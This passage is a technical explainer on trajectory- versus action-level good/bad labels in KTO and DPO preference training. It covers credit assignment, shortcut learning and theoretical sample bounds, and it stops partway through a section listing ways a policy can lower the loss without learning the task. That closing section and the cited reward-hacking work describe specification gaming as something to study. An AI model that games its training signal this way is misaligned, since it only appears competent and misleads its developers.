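# Trajectory-level and action-level good-or-bad labels in preference optimisation, and the risk of learning shortcuts

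## What are trajectory-level and action-level desirability labels?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a model directly on judgements of its behaviour, without first fitting a separate model to predict those judgements. Engineers use it to train chatbots, language models that reason or search the web, and robots. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In the simplest kind of feedback, a judge (a person, a program or another model) gives a piece of behaviour a desirability label, which marks it as either desirable or undesirable without comparing it to any other behaviour.

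Trajectory-level and action-level labels differ in how much behaviour they cover. A trajectory-level label covers a whole attempt at a task and usually records success or failure. An action-level label covers one decision within the attempt, such as a motor command or a step of reasoning.

### One failed attempt, labelled twice

Suppose a robot arm has 50 steps to pick up a cup. For the first 39 steps, it reaches towards the cup correctly. At step 40, the gripper closes on the rim at a bad angle. The cup slips out and falls, and the arm keeps lifting for the last ten steps with nothing in its grip. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and commands.

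Under a trajectory-level scheme this attempt gets one label: undesirable. Under an action-level scheme it gets fifty. Steps 1 to 39 are desirable, step 40 is undesirable, and steps 41 to 50 are desirable too if the judge reasons that they are ordinary lifting commands and did not cause the drop. (A stricter judge might object to lifting an empty gripper.)

The single label takes much less work to collect, and recent robot systems rely on it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a shared policy across 96 robots, with operators recording whether each attempt succeeded and resetting the scene. *TraceFlow* (2026) steers a robot policy with one outcome bit per attempt and no other label. Making fifty separate judgements requires more human effort or an automatic judge. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trains language models to play a language game, used desirable and undesirable marks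 assigned by hand. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) prompted a 70-billion-parameter language model to mark each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect.

### The DPO and KTO losses

A label changes a policy only through a loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The two losses that matter most here both compare the policy with a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a situation $x$ and a behaviour $y$, the comparison is the log-ratio: the log of the policy's probability for $y$ divided by the reference policy's. Written as a difference of two logs, it is

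$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Every behaviour's log-ratio starts at zero, rises to about 0.69 if training doubles the behaviour's probability, and falls to about −0.69 if training halves it.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the log-ratio can stand in for a reward. Their method, DPO, learns from pairs in which a judge preferred behaviour $y_w$ to behaviour $y_l$ in the same situation:

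$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w) - \beta\, r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy drifts from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred behaviour gains probability relative to the rejected one. The derivation needs a pair because the reward that corresponds to a policy equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the situation and is impractical to compute. Subtracting one behaviour's reward from the other's cancels this term, provided both behaviours respond to the same situation.

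Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, removes the need for a partner. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took its form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

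The log-ratio $r$ measures how much more likely training has made this behaviour. The loss falls as $r$ rises for a desirable example, and as $r$ drops for an undesirable one.

The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference, which is the average log-ratio over everything the policy might do in that situation. DPO compares the log-ratio of a preferred behaviour with that of its rejected partner, while KTO compares each behaviour's log-ratio with $z_0$. If a blunt change to the policy raises the log-ratio of a desirable example, it also raises $z_0$, which cancels the gain. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy repeatedly, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each input in a training batch with an output that belongs to a different input, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace any negative result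 with zero. The estimate is biased but takes little compute. Training treats it as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. They matter when one label is rare, such as success for a robot that still fails most of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest keeping the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one success for every ten failures, $\lambda_D$ should therefore be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. The leading $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable example and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one, and it only keeps the loss from going negative.

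The sigmoid is steepest where $r$ equals $z_0$ and almost flat far from it, so examples that the policy already handles well or gets badly wrong have little influence on training. This protects training from some mislabelled examples, but it can also prevent the policy from learning from hard examples that are correctly labelled.

Because the KTO loss takes one example at a time, the data can be imbalanced or entirely unpaired. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples when training one 7-billion-parameter model, and it still beat DPO. In another test they kept only one answer per prompt, so there were no pairs. That KTO model won 63.1% of comparisons against a baseline, while a DPO model trained on the full pairs won 60.0%. The error margins overlap, so the result suggests only that KTO did no worse without pairs. *Bathys* (2026), a project on web-search agents, drew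 unpaired labelled trajectories for KTO and pairs for DPO from the same pool of data, and KTO gave the stronger and more stable model. That comparison changed both the loss and the data format, so it cannot separate their effects.

### KTO for a trajectory and KTO for an action

In the KTO formula, $y$ can be all fifty commands of the cup attempt or just the fortieth. If $r_t$ is the log-ratio of the action at step $t$, the log-ratio of the whole trajectory is the sum $\sum_t r_t$. This is because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. Given the action, the world's response has the same probability under either policy, so the response probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which applies DPO to whole robot trajectories,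 uses this identity.

Let $s$ be +1 for a desirable label and −1 for an undesirable one. Trajectory-level KTO is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\lambda_\tau \Big(1 - \sigma\Big(s_\tau\, \beta \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t - z_0\Big)\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

and action-level KTO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \Big(1 - \sigma\big(s_t\, \beta\, (r_t - z_0)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

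The trajectory-level loss sums the log-ratios and applies the sigmoid once, using the whole attempt's label $s_\tau$. The action-level loss applies the sigmoid to each action separately, using that action's label $s_t$, and then averages the results. The losses otherwise have the same structure, but the constants need rescaling because a sum of fifty log-ratios and a single log-ratio have different typical sizes. For this reason, Lin and colleagues, who add the two losses together, give the action-level loss its own $z_0$ and $\beta$.

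A calculation for the cup attempt shows the effect of the change. With $\beta$ = 0.1, both weights set to 1 and, for simplicity, $z_0$ = 0, both losses are 0.5 before training. Suppose policy A makes the bad grasp at step 40 much less likely, with a log-ratio of −5, and leaves the other actions unchanged. Policy B makes each of the fifty actions slightly less likely, with a log-ratio of −0.1 each. The log-ratios sum to −5 for both policies, so both have a trajectory-level loss of 0.378. The action-level loss falls slightly to 0.498 for policy A but rises to 0.502 for policy B, because policy B also makes the 49 actions that the judge labelled desirable less likely.

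The position of the sigmoid and the source of the label are separate choices. An engineer can copy the failure label of the cup attempt onto all fifty actions and use the action-level formula. The loss then treats each action separately, but the data still contain only one bit of judgement per attempt. A gain from action-level training is therefore evidence that finer labels help only if the labels differed within a trajectory.

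### Why unpaired labels suit robots

DPO requires two behaviours from the same situation. These are easy to collect from a language model, which can be given the same text again and sampled for another continuation. They are harder to collect from a physical robot. If it drops a cup, someone has to return the cup, arm and gripper to their earlier positions, to within millimetres, before the robot can try a different grasp. A simulator avoids this problem by restoring a saved state.

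In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) give this irreversibility as a reason for building on KTO. They apply the KTO loss to single actions of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They label the last ten actions before a human takes over the controls as undesirable. KTO doesn't need a better action to pair with each of these, so nobody has to replay the moment of failure.

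Pairs of whole trajectories are easier to build than pairs of actions, because only the starting scene has to match. Zhang and colleagues build them by sampling many attempts at a task, ranking them and pairing the best with the worst. Xia and colleagues consider even this infeasible outside the laboratory. That seems too strong as a general claim, since operators of robot fleets already reset scenes between attempts, but resetting a scene by hand is approximate and takes work. KTO can still use unpaired attempts.

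### Between the two extremes

Whole trajectories and single actions are two of several units that feedback can apply to. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts work on language models by whether the feedback applies to a token (a word or piece of a word), a reasoning step, a sentence or a turn of conversation. Unpaired labels make it easy to switch between units. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) applies KTO to every sentence of a long answer by treating the sentence as a completion of everything before it. A sentence counts as desirable only if evidence supports all of its factual claims. DPO would have required a competing sentence for each position.

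In robotics, the usual unit between a single action and a whole trajectory is the segment, a run of consecutive actions. The cup attempt divides into a reach, a grasp and a lift, so three labels would locate the fault in the grasp without labelling each motor command. What counts as one action is also a choice, because many VLAs output a short chunk of commands at a time, and a label on a chunk is slightly coarser than a label on a command.

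Finer labels have drawbacks besides taking more of the judge's time. Liu and colleagues warn that token-level training is sensitive to errors in individual tokens. They also warn that step-level training needs a reliable way to divide a solution into steps, and may improve each step while making the whole solution worse. A method can also divide a task into parts without giving finer feedback. GRAPE splits each robot task into stages and scores every stage, but then combines the scores into one number per trajectory, and the policy learns only from comparisons between whole trajectories.

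### What a label on an action should mean

"Desirable" is easy to define for a whole attempt: the cup ends up in the gripper or it does not. For one action the natural standard is the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. In symbols,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the reward to expect if the policy simply carries on from $s$. Say the robot, with its gripper poised over the cup, goes on to succeed 60% of the time, but only 10% of the time after this particular grasp. With a reward of 1 for success, the advantage of the grasp is −0.5.

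Ideally, an action-level label is the sign of the action's advantage, so an action is desirable if its advantage is positive and undesirable if it is negative. The label doesn't record how large a mistake was, and this rule doesn't determine a label when the advantage is zero. In the last ten steps of the cup attempt, for example, the cup is on the floor and out of reach, so no command changes the outcome and the judge's choice of label is arbitrary.

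Immediate reward would be a poorer standard than advantage. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) describe two segments that both fall short of a goal, one moving towards it and the other away. If reward comes only at the goal, both segments earn nothing, yet any observer would prefer the first. Advantage distinguishes the two, and the paper measures it against the best possible policy instead of the current one, so it shows how far an action falls short of the best choice. Either version is hard to judge, because the judge must estimate what would have happened next. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption, that the judge understands only how events unfold under the policy being shown.

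*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proved that for text generation, under the optimal policy, $\beta$ times each token's log-ratio equals that token's advantage. Raising the log-ratios of good actions and lowering those of bad ones therefore moves them in the right direction. The proof relies on each chosen token fully determining the next state of the text. Rafailov and colleagues caution that their interpretation does not generally carry over to continuous spaces, and most robot commands are continuous.

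When only the outcome of an attempt is known, training has to work out which actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. With action-level labels, the labeller solves this problem for the cup attempt by marking each action as good or bad. A trajectory-level label leaves the problem to the training process, which can make progress only by comparing many attempts.

A policy may also fit its labels without solving that problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows well in ordinary photographs but fail when the cow isn't on grass. The training photographs mostly showed cows on grassland, so detecting grass was enough. A shortcut is behaviour like this, which fits the training labels by using a feature that stops working when conditions change. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut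 Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define shortcut learning in robots as reliance on factors irrelevant to the task, such as the camera's viewpoint. It can occur when those factors correlate with relevant ones in the training data.

The cup robot could learn such a shortcut. If the cup was in nearly the same place in every successful attempt, a policy could match the success labels by making one fixed reaching motion, with little adjustment for the cup's position. Such stereotyped behaviour, which hardly varies with the situation, would look like skill only while the cup stayed near that place.

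One label per attempt may therefore be too vague for a policy to learn which of its actions were good. Training on such labels may also lead the policy to learn shortcuts that labels on single actions would have ruled out.

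## How much does one label on a whole trajectory say about each action?

Training on a trajectory-level label changes the probability of every action in the attempt, including those that didn't affect the outcome. Identifying the actions that mattered sometimes takes a lot of data, and in other cases it is impossible with any number of attempts.

### One coefficient for every action

Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, each taken against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write $x_t$ for the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. Let $\ell_\tau$ be one attempt's contribution to the trajectory-level KTO loss, which applies a single sigmoid to the summed log-ratios. The slope of the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. Since $z_0$ and the reference policy count as constants, only the $\log \pi_\theta$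 inside each log-ratio responds to a change in $\theta$. The chain rule then gives the direction of the training step:

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\tau = s_\tau\, c_\tau \sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_t|x_t), \qquad c_\tau=\lambda_\tau\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))$$

with $u=\beta(\sum_t r_t - z_0)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues derive the same expression for a single labelled output. The coefficient $c_\tau$ depends on the attempt as a whole and carries no index $t$. Every action's log-probability therefore gets the same push, upwards after a success and downwards after a failure.

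For the failed cup attempt, with $\beta$ = 0.1, a weight of 1 and all log-ratios at zero, the coefficient under the trajectory-level loss is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Training therefore pushes down the probability of the 49 good actions as strongly as that of the bad grasp. Under the action-level loss, each action has its own coefficient, which is positive for the 49 good actions and negative for the grasp. Each is 0.0005 in size because that loss averages over fifty steps.

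Actions with equal coefficients can still change in probability by different amounts. If the policy was almost certain to take an action, the gradient of that action's log-probability is close to zero, so its probability barely changes. Unlikely actions shift more. This helps when the mistake was a rare slip among routine commands, but it would also penalise a rare and clever correction.

How far the sigmoid has flattened also depends on all the actions together. Suppose training has lowered all fifty log-ratios by 0.8. Their sum is then −40, and the coefficient has dropped to about 0.0018, or 7% of its starting value. The bad grasp still has 45% of its original probability, but this attempt now does little to reduce it further, because the blameless actions account for most of the fall in the sum.

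DPO on whole trajectories also shares one coefficient across all actions, pushing up the probability of every action in the preferred attempt and pushing down that of every action in the rejected one. One advantage over KTO is that if both attempts open with the same commands in the same situations, the terms for those commands cancel within the pair. KTO doesn't pair attempts, so any cancelling has to happen across separate attempts.

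### What many attempts add

Across attempts, the pushes on an ordinary action cancel out. An ordinary reach towards the cup appears in successes and failures alike, so if half of all attempts succeed, it gets as many upward pushes of 0.025 as downward ones. A bad grasp appears mostly in failures, so it is pushed down overall.

The cancelling doesn't depend on a success rate of one half. Suppose the reference policy itself produced the attempts and training is at its first step. The average training step is then

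$$\frac{\beta(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)}{4}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|x_t)\Big]$$

where $A$ is the advantage, with a reward of 1 for success. A robot that fails nine times out of ten pushes its ordinary reaches down far more often than up, but it does the same to every alternative. The probabilities in any one situation must sum to one, so a push that all the options share has no effect on average. What survives is the advantage, the very quantity whose sign a good action-level label would record.

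So one label per attempt moves training in the right direction on average, at least at the start. This becomes less reliable as training continues, because the coefficients diverge and the policy no longer matches the one that produced the data. It also fails for attempts recorded from people or other robots. If a dataset shows only one command in some situation, and mostly in failures, training lowers that command's probability and raises the probability of commands nobody has tried.

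Even where the average is right, single attempts scatter widely around it. With outcome labels alone, any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on the difference the step makes to the distribution of outcomes, as *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out in an analysis of multi-stage operations and reasoning. Take an action that raises the success rate from 40% to 60% and occurs in half of $n$ attempts. The standard error of the measured gap is

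$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{n/2}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{n/2}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.96}{n}}$$

The gap of 0.2 is two standard errors wide when $n$ = 96, but an experiment of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 190 attempts. The 96 rises to 267 if the action occurs in only a tenth of attempts, or to about 1,600 if the action raises success by five points instead of twenty.

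These numbers are for one action, and the cup attempt has fifty. At two standard errors, about one in twenty actions that don't affect the outcome will look helpful or harmful by luck, which means two or three of the fifty in any dataset of this size. The policy can learn these chance correlations as habits. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the same action recurs in the same situation, which rarely happens exactly with continuous motor commands. A real policy has to group similar moments together, and it may group them wrongly.

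Accurate action-level labels shorten the process a great deal. If each label is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three labels is right 97% of the time and a majority of five is right 99% of the time. An action that occurs in half of all attempts would get five labels in about ten attempts.

This result depends on the judge being right 90% of the time. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the better action is marked "desirable" in 60% of cases and the alternative in 40%. The success label gives the same percentages, so the judge would still need 96 attempts. For this action, the success label already works like an action-level label that is right 60% of the time. A finer label is worth collecting only if the judge can tell more from the action itself than from its outcome. That is easy when a gripper closes on a rim, but hard when one approach angle is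 slightly better than another.

### A label on a sum leaves the parts open

More data reduces noise, but it may not show how much each action contributed to the outcome. The trajectory-level loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios, and many sets of fifty log-ratios have the same sum. Suppose a fast approach and a tilted grasp always occur together in the recorded attempts, and the pair should lower the sum by 5. The labels fit equally well if the approach gets −5 and the grasp 0, if the approach gets 0 and the grasp −5, or if the approach gets +3 and the grasp −8. More attempts of the same kind would not determine the split, but even one slow approach followed by a tilted grasp would start to do so.

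In a small dataset, the choices at two steps can be perfectly correlated by chance. Suppose each of the fifty steps offers two options and the policy picks by coin toss. Over ten attempts, the choices at any given pair of steps have a 1 in 512 chance of always matching or always being opposite. There are 1,225 pairs, so on average two or three of them will do so. With twenty attempts, these coincidences almost disappear, but correlations caused by how an operator or policy behaves remain.

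*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when training estimates the value of each action from labels on whole segments. The data were pairs of 64-step segments from ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, with a label marking the better segment of each pair. A separate network learned to estimate an advantage for each step, but its training constrained only the sum of those advantages over a segment. The policy then learned by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight where the estimated advantage was higher. One version gave every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total. The other weighted each action by its own estimated advantage.

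With 500 comparisons, policies trained with the shared weight succeeded in 78% of trials, against 63% to 67% (depending on the type of network) for those trained with a weight per step. With 50 comparisons, the success rates were 51% to 52% against 40% to 44%. Plain imitation, which ignored the labels, reached 46%, so with little data, inferring credit for each step was worse than assigning no credit.

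Two further tests support the explanation. In the first, Taranovic and colleagues kept an advantage network trained on 64-step segments and shortened only the segments whose steps shared a weight during policy training. Success fell from 78.2% at 64 steps to 75.8% at 32, 69.9% at 16 and 64.3% at 8. In the second, they measured how well each trained policy preserved an expert policy's ranking of behaviour. The rank correlation was 0.22 with shared weights and 0.05 with a separate weight for each step. Even 0.22 is weak, so the better policies succeeded without reproducing much of the expert's ranking.

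Both versions learned from the same segment labels, so the experiment tests only how training uses a coarse label. It doesn't show that trajectory-level labels are better than action-level ones. The data also suited the shared weight. Each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so good actions mostly appeared alongside other good actions, and the segment's label was a fair label for each step. Taranovic and colleagues expect per-step weights to do better where a segment mixes good and bad actions. The cup attempt, with 49 sound actions and one bad one, is an extreme example of such a mixture.

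Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model trained on similar comparisons in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In a box-closing task, the model's rewards were almost flat along each segment, while the true reward varied strongly. They attribute this to the loss, which only requires the preferred segment's total reward to be higher and changes the model little after that. Slightly higher rewards at every step satisfy the loss as well as a much higher reward at the decisive moment.

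Their remedy, search-based preference weighting, brings in a successful demonstration. For each step of a labelled segment, the method finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The step's weight is

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\kappa)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-d_k/\kappa)}$$

where a small $\kappa$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The reward model then learns from the weighted sum of step rewards instead of the plain sum. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% for a standard reward model to 46.8%. With 200 comparisons, success on a sweeping task rose from 23.2% to 74.8%. The gains were not uniform: on a task that involved pulling a handle, a rival method that learns from ranked lists did better at both sizes.

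The standard model had no demonstration, so those gains combine extra information with better credit assignment. But Gao and colleagues report that their method also beat earlier ones that use both demonstrations and preferences, which makes the weighting a more likely cause. The rule gives the most weight to steps that resemble the demonstration, and in a failed trajectory these are not always the steps that caused the failure. In the failed cup attempt, for example, it would give more weight to the sound reach than to the bad grasp.

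When a reward function ranks two trajectories wrongly, training can correct it by raising the preferred trajectory's reward or by lowering the other's, and the comparison does not determine which. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this problem underspecified and settle it with a prior assumption. They study hand-written rewards, which tend to score bad behaviour too highly, so their method favours lowering rewards. The assumption supplies information that the labels lack, as the demonstration does in Gao and colleagues' method.

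### The case that coarse labels are enough

A theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, suggests that all this matters less than it seems. Their learner sees $n$ recorded trajectories and only the total reward of each. It fits a reward function for single steps by least squares, choosing the candidate whose sums best match the totals. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the fitted rewards predict. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

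$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The error shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so a learner can convert totals into step rewards and pass them to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that coarse labels are no harder to learn from, up to powers of the trajectory's length, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

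The quantity $C(\pi)$ expresses the coverage assumption:

$$C(\pi)=\max_{t,\,x,\,a}\;\frac{d^{\pi}_t(x,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_t(x,a)}$$

Here $d_t(x,a)$ is the probability of being in situation $x$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. The data must contain every situation and action that the new policy would visit, at a rate not too far below the new policy's own, but they need not contain its whole trajectories. For example, suppose the policy that generated the data picks one of two options with equal probability at each of fifty steps, the choices don't affect later situations, and the new policy always picks the first option. Each choice is then twice as common under the new policy as in the data, so $C$ = 2, but the whole trajectory is $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as common.

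Totals can suffice even though errors in the parts can cancel, because of the Markov property: what happens next depends only on the present situation and action. A fitted reward might overrate some reaches by 0.3 and underrate others by 0.3, with opposite errors in the grasps that follow. If all attempts pass through one situation, with the gripper over the cup, the choice of grasp there can't depend on which reach came before. Some overrated reaches will therefore be followed by overrated grasps, making those totals wrong by 0.6, and the least-squares fit penalises this error.

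The fit can still rate every reach 0.3 too high and every grasp 0.3 too low. These errors cancel, so every policy that passes through the poised position gets the same total as before, and the choice of policy doesn't change. The theorem therefore guarantees a correct comparison of policies, but not correct credit for each action.

Small robot datasets break the assumptions in several ways. If the cup stood on the left in all forty recorded attempts, a policy that reaches right will visit situations with zero probability in the data, which makes $C$ infinite. Human operators break the Markov condition because their habits link steps in ways the situation doesn't explain. For example, someone who approaches fast may also tend to tilt the gripper. The mixed data of Taranovic and colleagues have the same kind of link, since a segment's early actions reveal which of the four policies produced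 it. Cameras can also miss things that affect the outcome, such as a wet cup.

Even with perfect coverage, the bound is useful only with a large number of trajectories. If $T$ = 50 and $C$ = 2, and we ignore the constant and the logarithm, the bound falls below 1 only after $T^3C$ = 250,000 trajectories. Total reward in this setting lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Real learning may be much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem gives no assurance of that to an engineer with two hundred trajectories.

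Jia and colleagues also prove a version for DPO with pairs of whole trajectories, assuming a world without randomness and limits on the policy's log-ratios. They note that when a language model's actions are tokens, each situation contains all the text so far, so the final situation contains the entire trajectory. Coverage of situations and actions then amounts to coverage of whole trajectories, and the advantage disappears. The result is more useful for robots, because a robot's later situations need not contain its whole history.

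### A value for every token

Rafailov and colleagues defend whole-response labels from another direction. Their result that $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals its advantage under the optimal policy has a consequence for training on complete answers. If $R_t$ is the reward for the token at step $t$ and $V(x_t)$ is the best total still achievable from that point (less a penalty for straying from the reference policy), then

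$$\beta\, r_t = R_t + V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

Summed over the response, the values in the middle cancel in turn, which leaves

$$\sum_t R_t = V(x_0)+\beta\sum_t r_t$$

Two responses to the same prompt share $V(x_0)$, so it drops out of the comparison. Fitting the DPO loss to whole responses therefore fits a sum of token rewards, and the trained model's log-ratios give each token an implied value. The proof assumes that both responses start from the same text and are complete, and that the probability of preferring one depends on the difference between their summed rewards. KTO uses one response at a time, so it has no second $V(x_0)$ to subtract and the proof doesn't directly apply.

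Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. One post described a job offer of 38,000 dollars for an entry-level position. They changed a correct summary to say 250,000 dollars and a management position, then computed the implied reward of each token. The implied rewards of the false words stood out, while those of the other tokens stayed similar. This is encouraging because the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. However, the example is only an illustration, and they call for larger studies.

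The mathematics doesn't guarantee that the implied values are correct. Any policy has a log-ratio for every action, and so implies a value for each one. The two cup policies reached the same sum of −5, one by suppressing the bad grasp and the other by lowering all fifty actions slightly, but only the first locates the fault. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. The theorem shows that a policy trained on whole responses can represent the right credit, but whether it learns that credit depends on how the responses vary.

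### Slow or ambiguous

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that, with good coverage, learning from whole-trajectory labels takes on the order of $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward. Here the total is a sum of $T$ step rewards, each between 0 and 1. Their algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better. Learning from rewards at every step needs fewer trajectories by a factor of $T$. The hard examples behind the lower bound have only two actions and no randomness in the environment's response, so the extra factor comes from combining the step rewards into one number.

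When success requires every step to be right, however, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^T$ trajectories, even with good coverage. For example, suppose a lock has fifty switches and opens only if all are set correctly. In a dataset of random settings, each switch is correct in half the attempts, but the lock opens only about once in a million billion tries. Almost every label is therefore "failure" and carries almost no information about any one switch. Labelling each switch separately would reveal the combination almost at once.

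This doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which requires the outcome to be a sum of step rewards. A light that showed whether all the switches so far were correct would make the outcome such a sum, with a single reward at the last step. But the data would almost never contain the state "forty correct so far", so coverage would fail instead. This problem is usually less severe for robots because they start with some competence. A policy that gets each of fifty essential steps right 98% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts, so there are plenty of labelled successes and failures to compare.

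Learning from one reward per trajectory can be hard even when trajectories are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather their own attempts. Under a suitable coverage condition, a learner given one reward per attempt needs only about a factor of $T$ more attempts than one given a reward per step. But the paper also constructs two-step tasks where the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers through a curved function. On these tasks, a learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts if it sees the reward at each step, but a number exponential in $d$ if it sees only the total, because the sum hides the structure that made the problem easy.

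Trajectory-level labels are enough to identify which actions matter, though only after many attempts, when successes and failures both occur reasonably often, the relevant actions vary independently of one another, and the policy can observe whatever affects the next step. The labels remain ambiguous, however many similar attempts are added, when two actions always occur together, when an important alternative never appears, or when the real cause is out of the camera's view. If two actions have always occurred together, an attempt with only one of them can show which one mattered, and so can a reliable label on either action.

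## How can a policy lower a preference loss without learning the task?

Many policies can fit the same trajectory-level labels, and some of them do the task no better than the initial policy. The KTO and DPO losses depend only on how training has changed the probability of recorded behaviour, not on whether the trained policy can pick up the cup.

In effect, training rewards the policy for sorting old attempts into two groups. In *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the preference loss for route planning as classification of pairs of sampled trajectories. They object that a pair whose rewards differ by 0.01 gives the same signal as one whose rewards differ by 10. Yi Ren adds in the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) that a language model can become more confident in correct responses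 without reasoning or generalising any better.

There are at least five ways for a policy to sort the attempts without learning what made them succeed.

### Easy actions can satisfy the sum

Suppose an attempt succeeded because of one well-judged grasp among fifty commands. If training gives every command a log-ratio of 0.5, which multiplies its probability by 1.65, the log-ratios sum to 25. With $\beta$ = 0.1 and $z_0$ taken as 0, the input to the sigmoid is 2.5. The trajectory-level KTO loss falls from 0.5 to 0.08 and the slope of the sigmoid from 0.25 to 0.07, so this attempt has little further influence on training. The loss and slope would be almost the same if the other 49 commands became more likely and the probability of the grasp didn't change.

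Learning the grasp could not have lowered the loss this far by itself. If the policy chose the right grasp 10% of the time at the start, learning to choose it every time would raise the grasp's log-ratio by 2.3 and lower the loss only from 0.5 to 0.44. That is less than a seventh of the reduction that comes from small changes to the other 49 actions, which don't matter to the task.

An action that is already almost certain can't become much more probable, so it can add little to the sum of log-ratios. Forty-nine actions, each with a probability of 95%, could add at most about 2.5 in total. Continuous motor commands don't have this limit, because their log-ratios compare probability densities, which can exceed 1.

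With continuous commands, the loss can fall even while the robot's motion stays the same. Suppose the policy outputs a bell curve for each of the seven numbers in a command, and the robot executes the centre of each curve. The cup stood on the left in every recorded success and on the right in every recorded failure. Training can narrow the curves by 7% when the cup is on the left and widen them by 7% when it is on the right. Each recorded command lies at the centre of its curves, so its log-ratio rises by about 0.5 in successes and falls by about 0.5 in failures, and the loss on every attempt drops to about 0.08. The centres haven't moved, so the robot behaves as it did before training. An exact $z_0$ would be just under 2, far too small to cancel log-ratio sums of 25.

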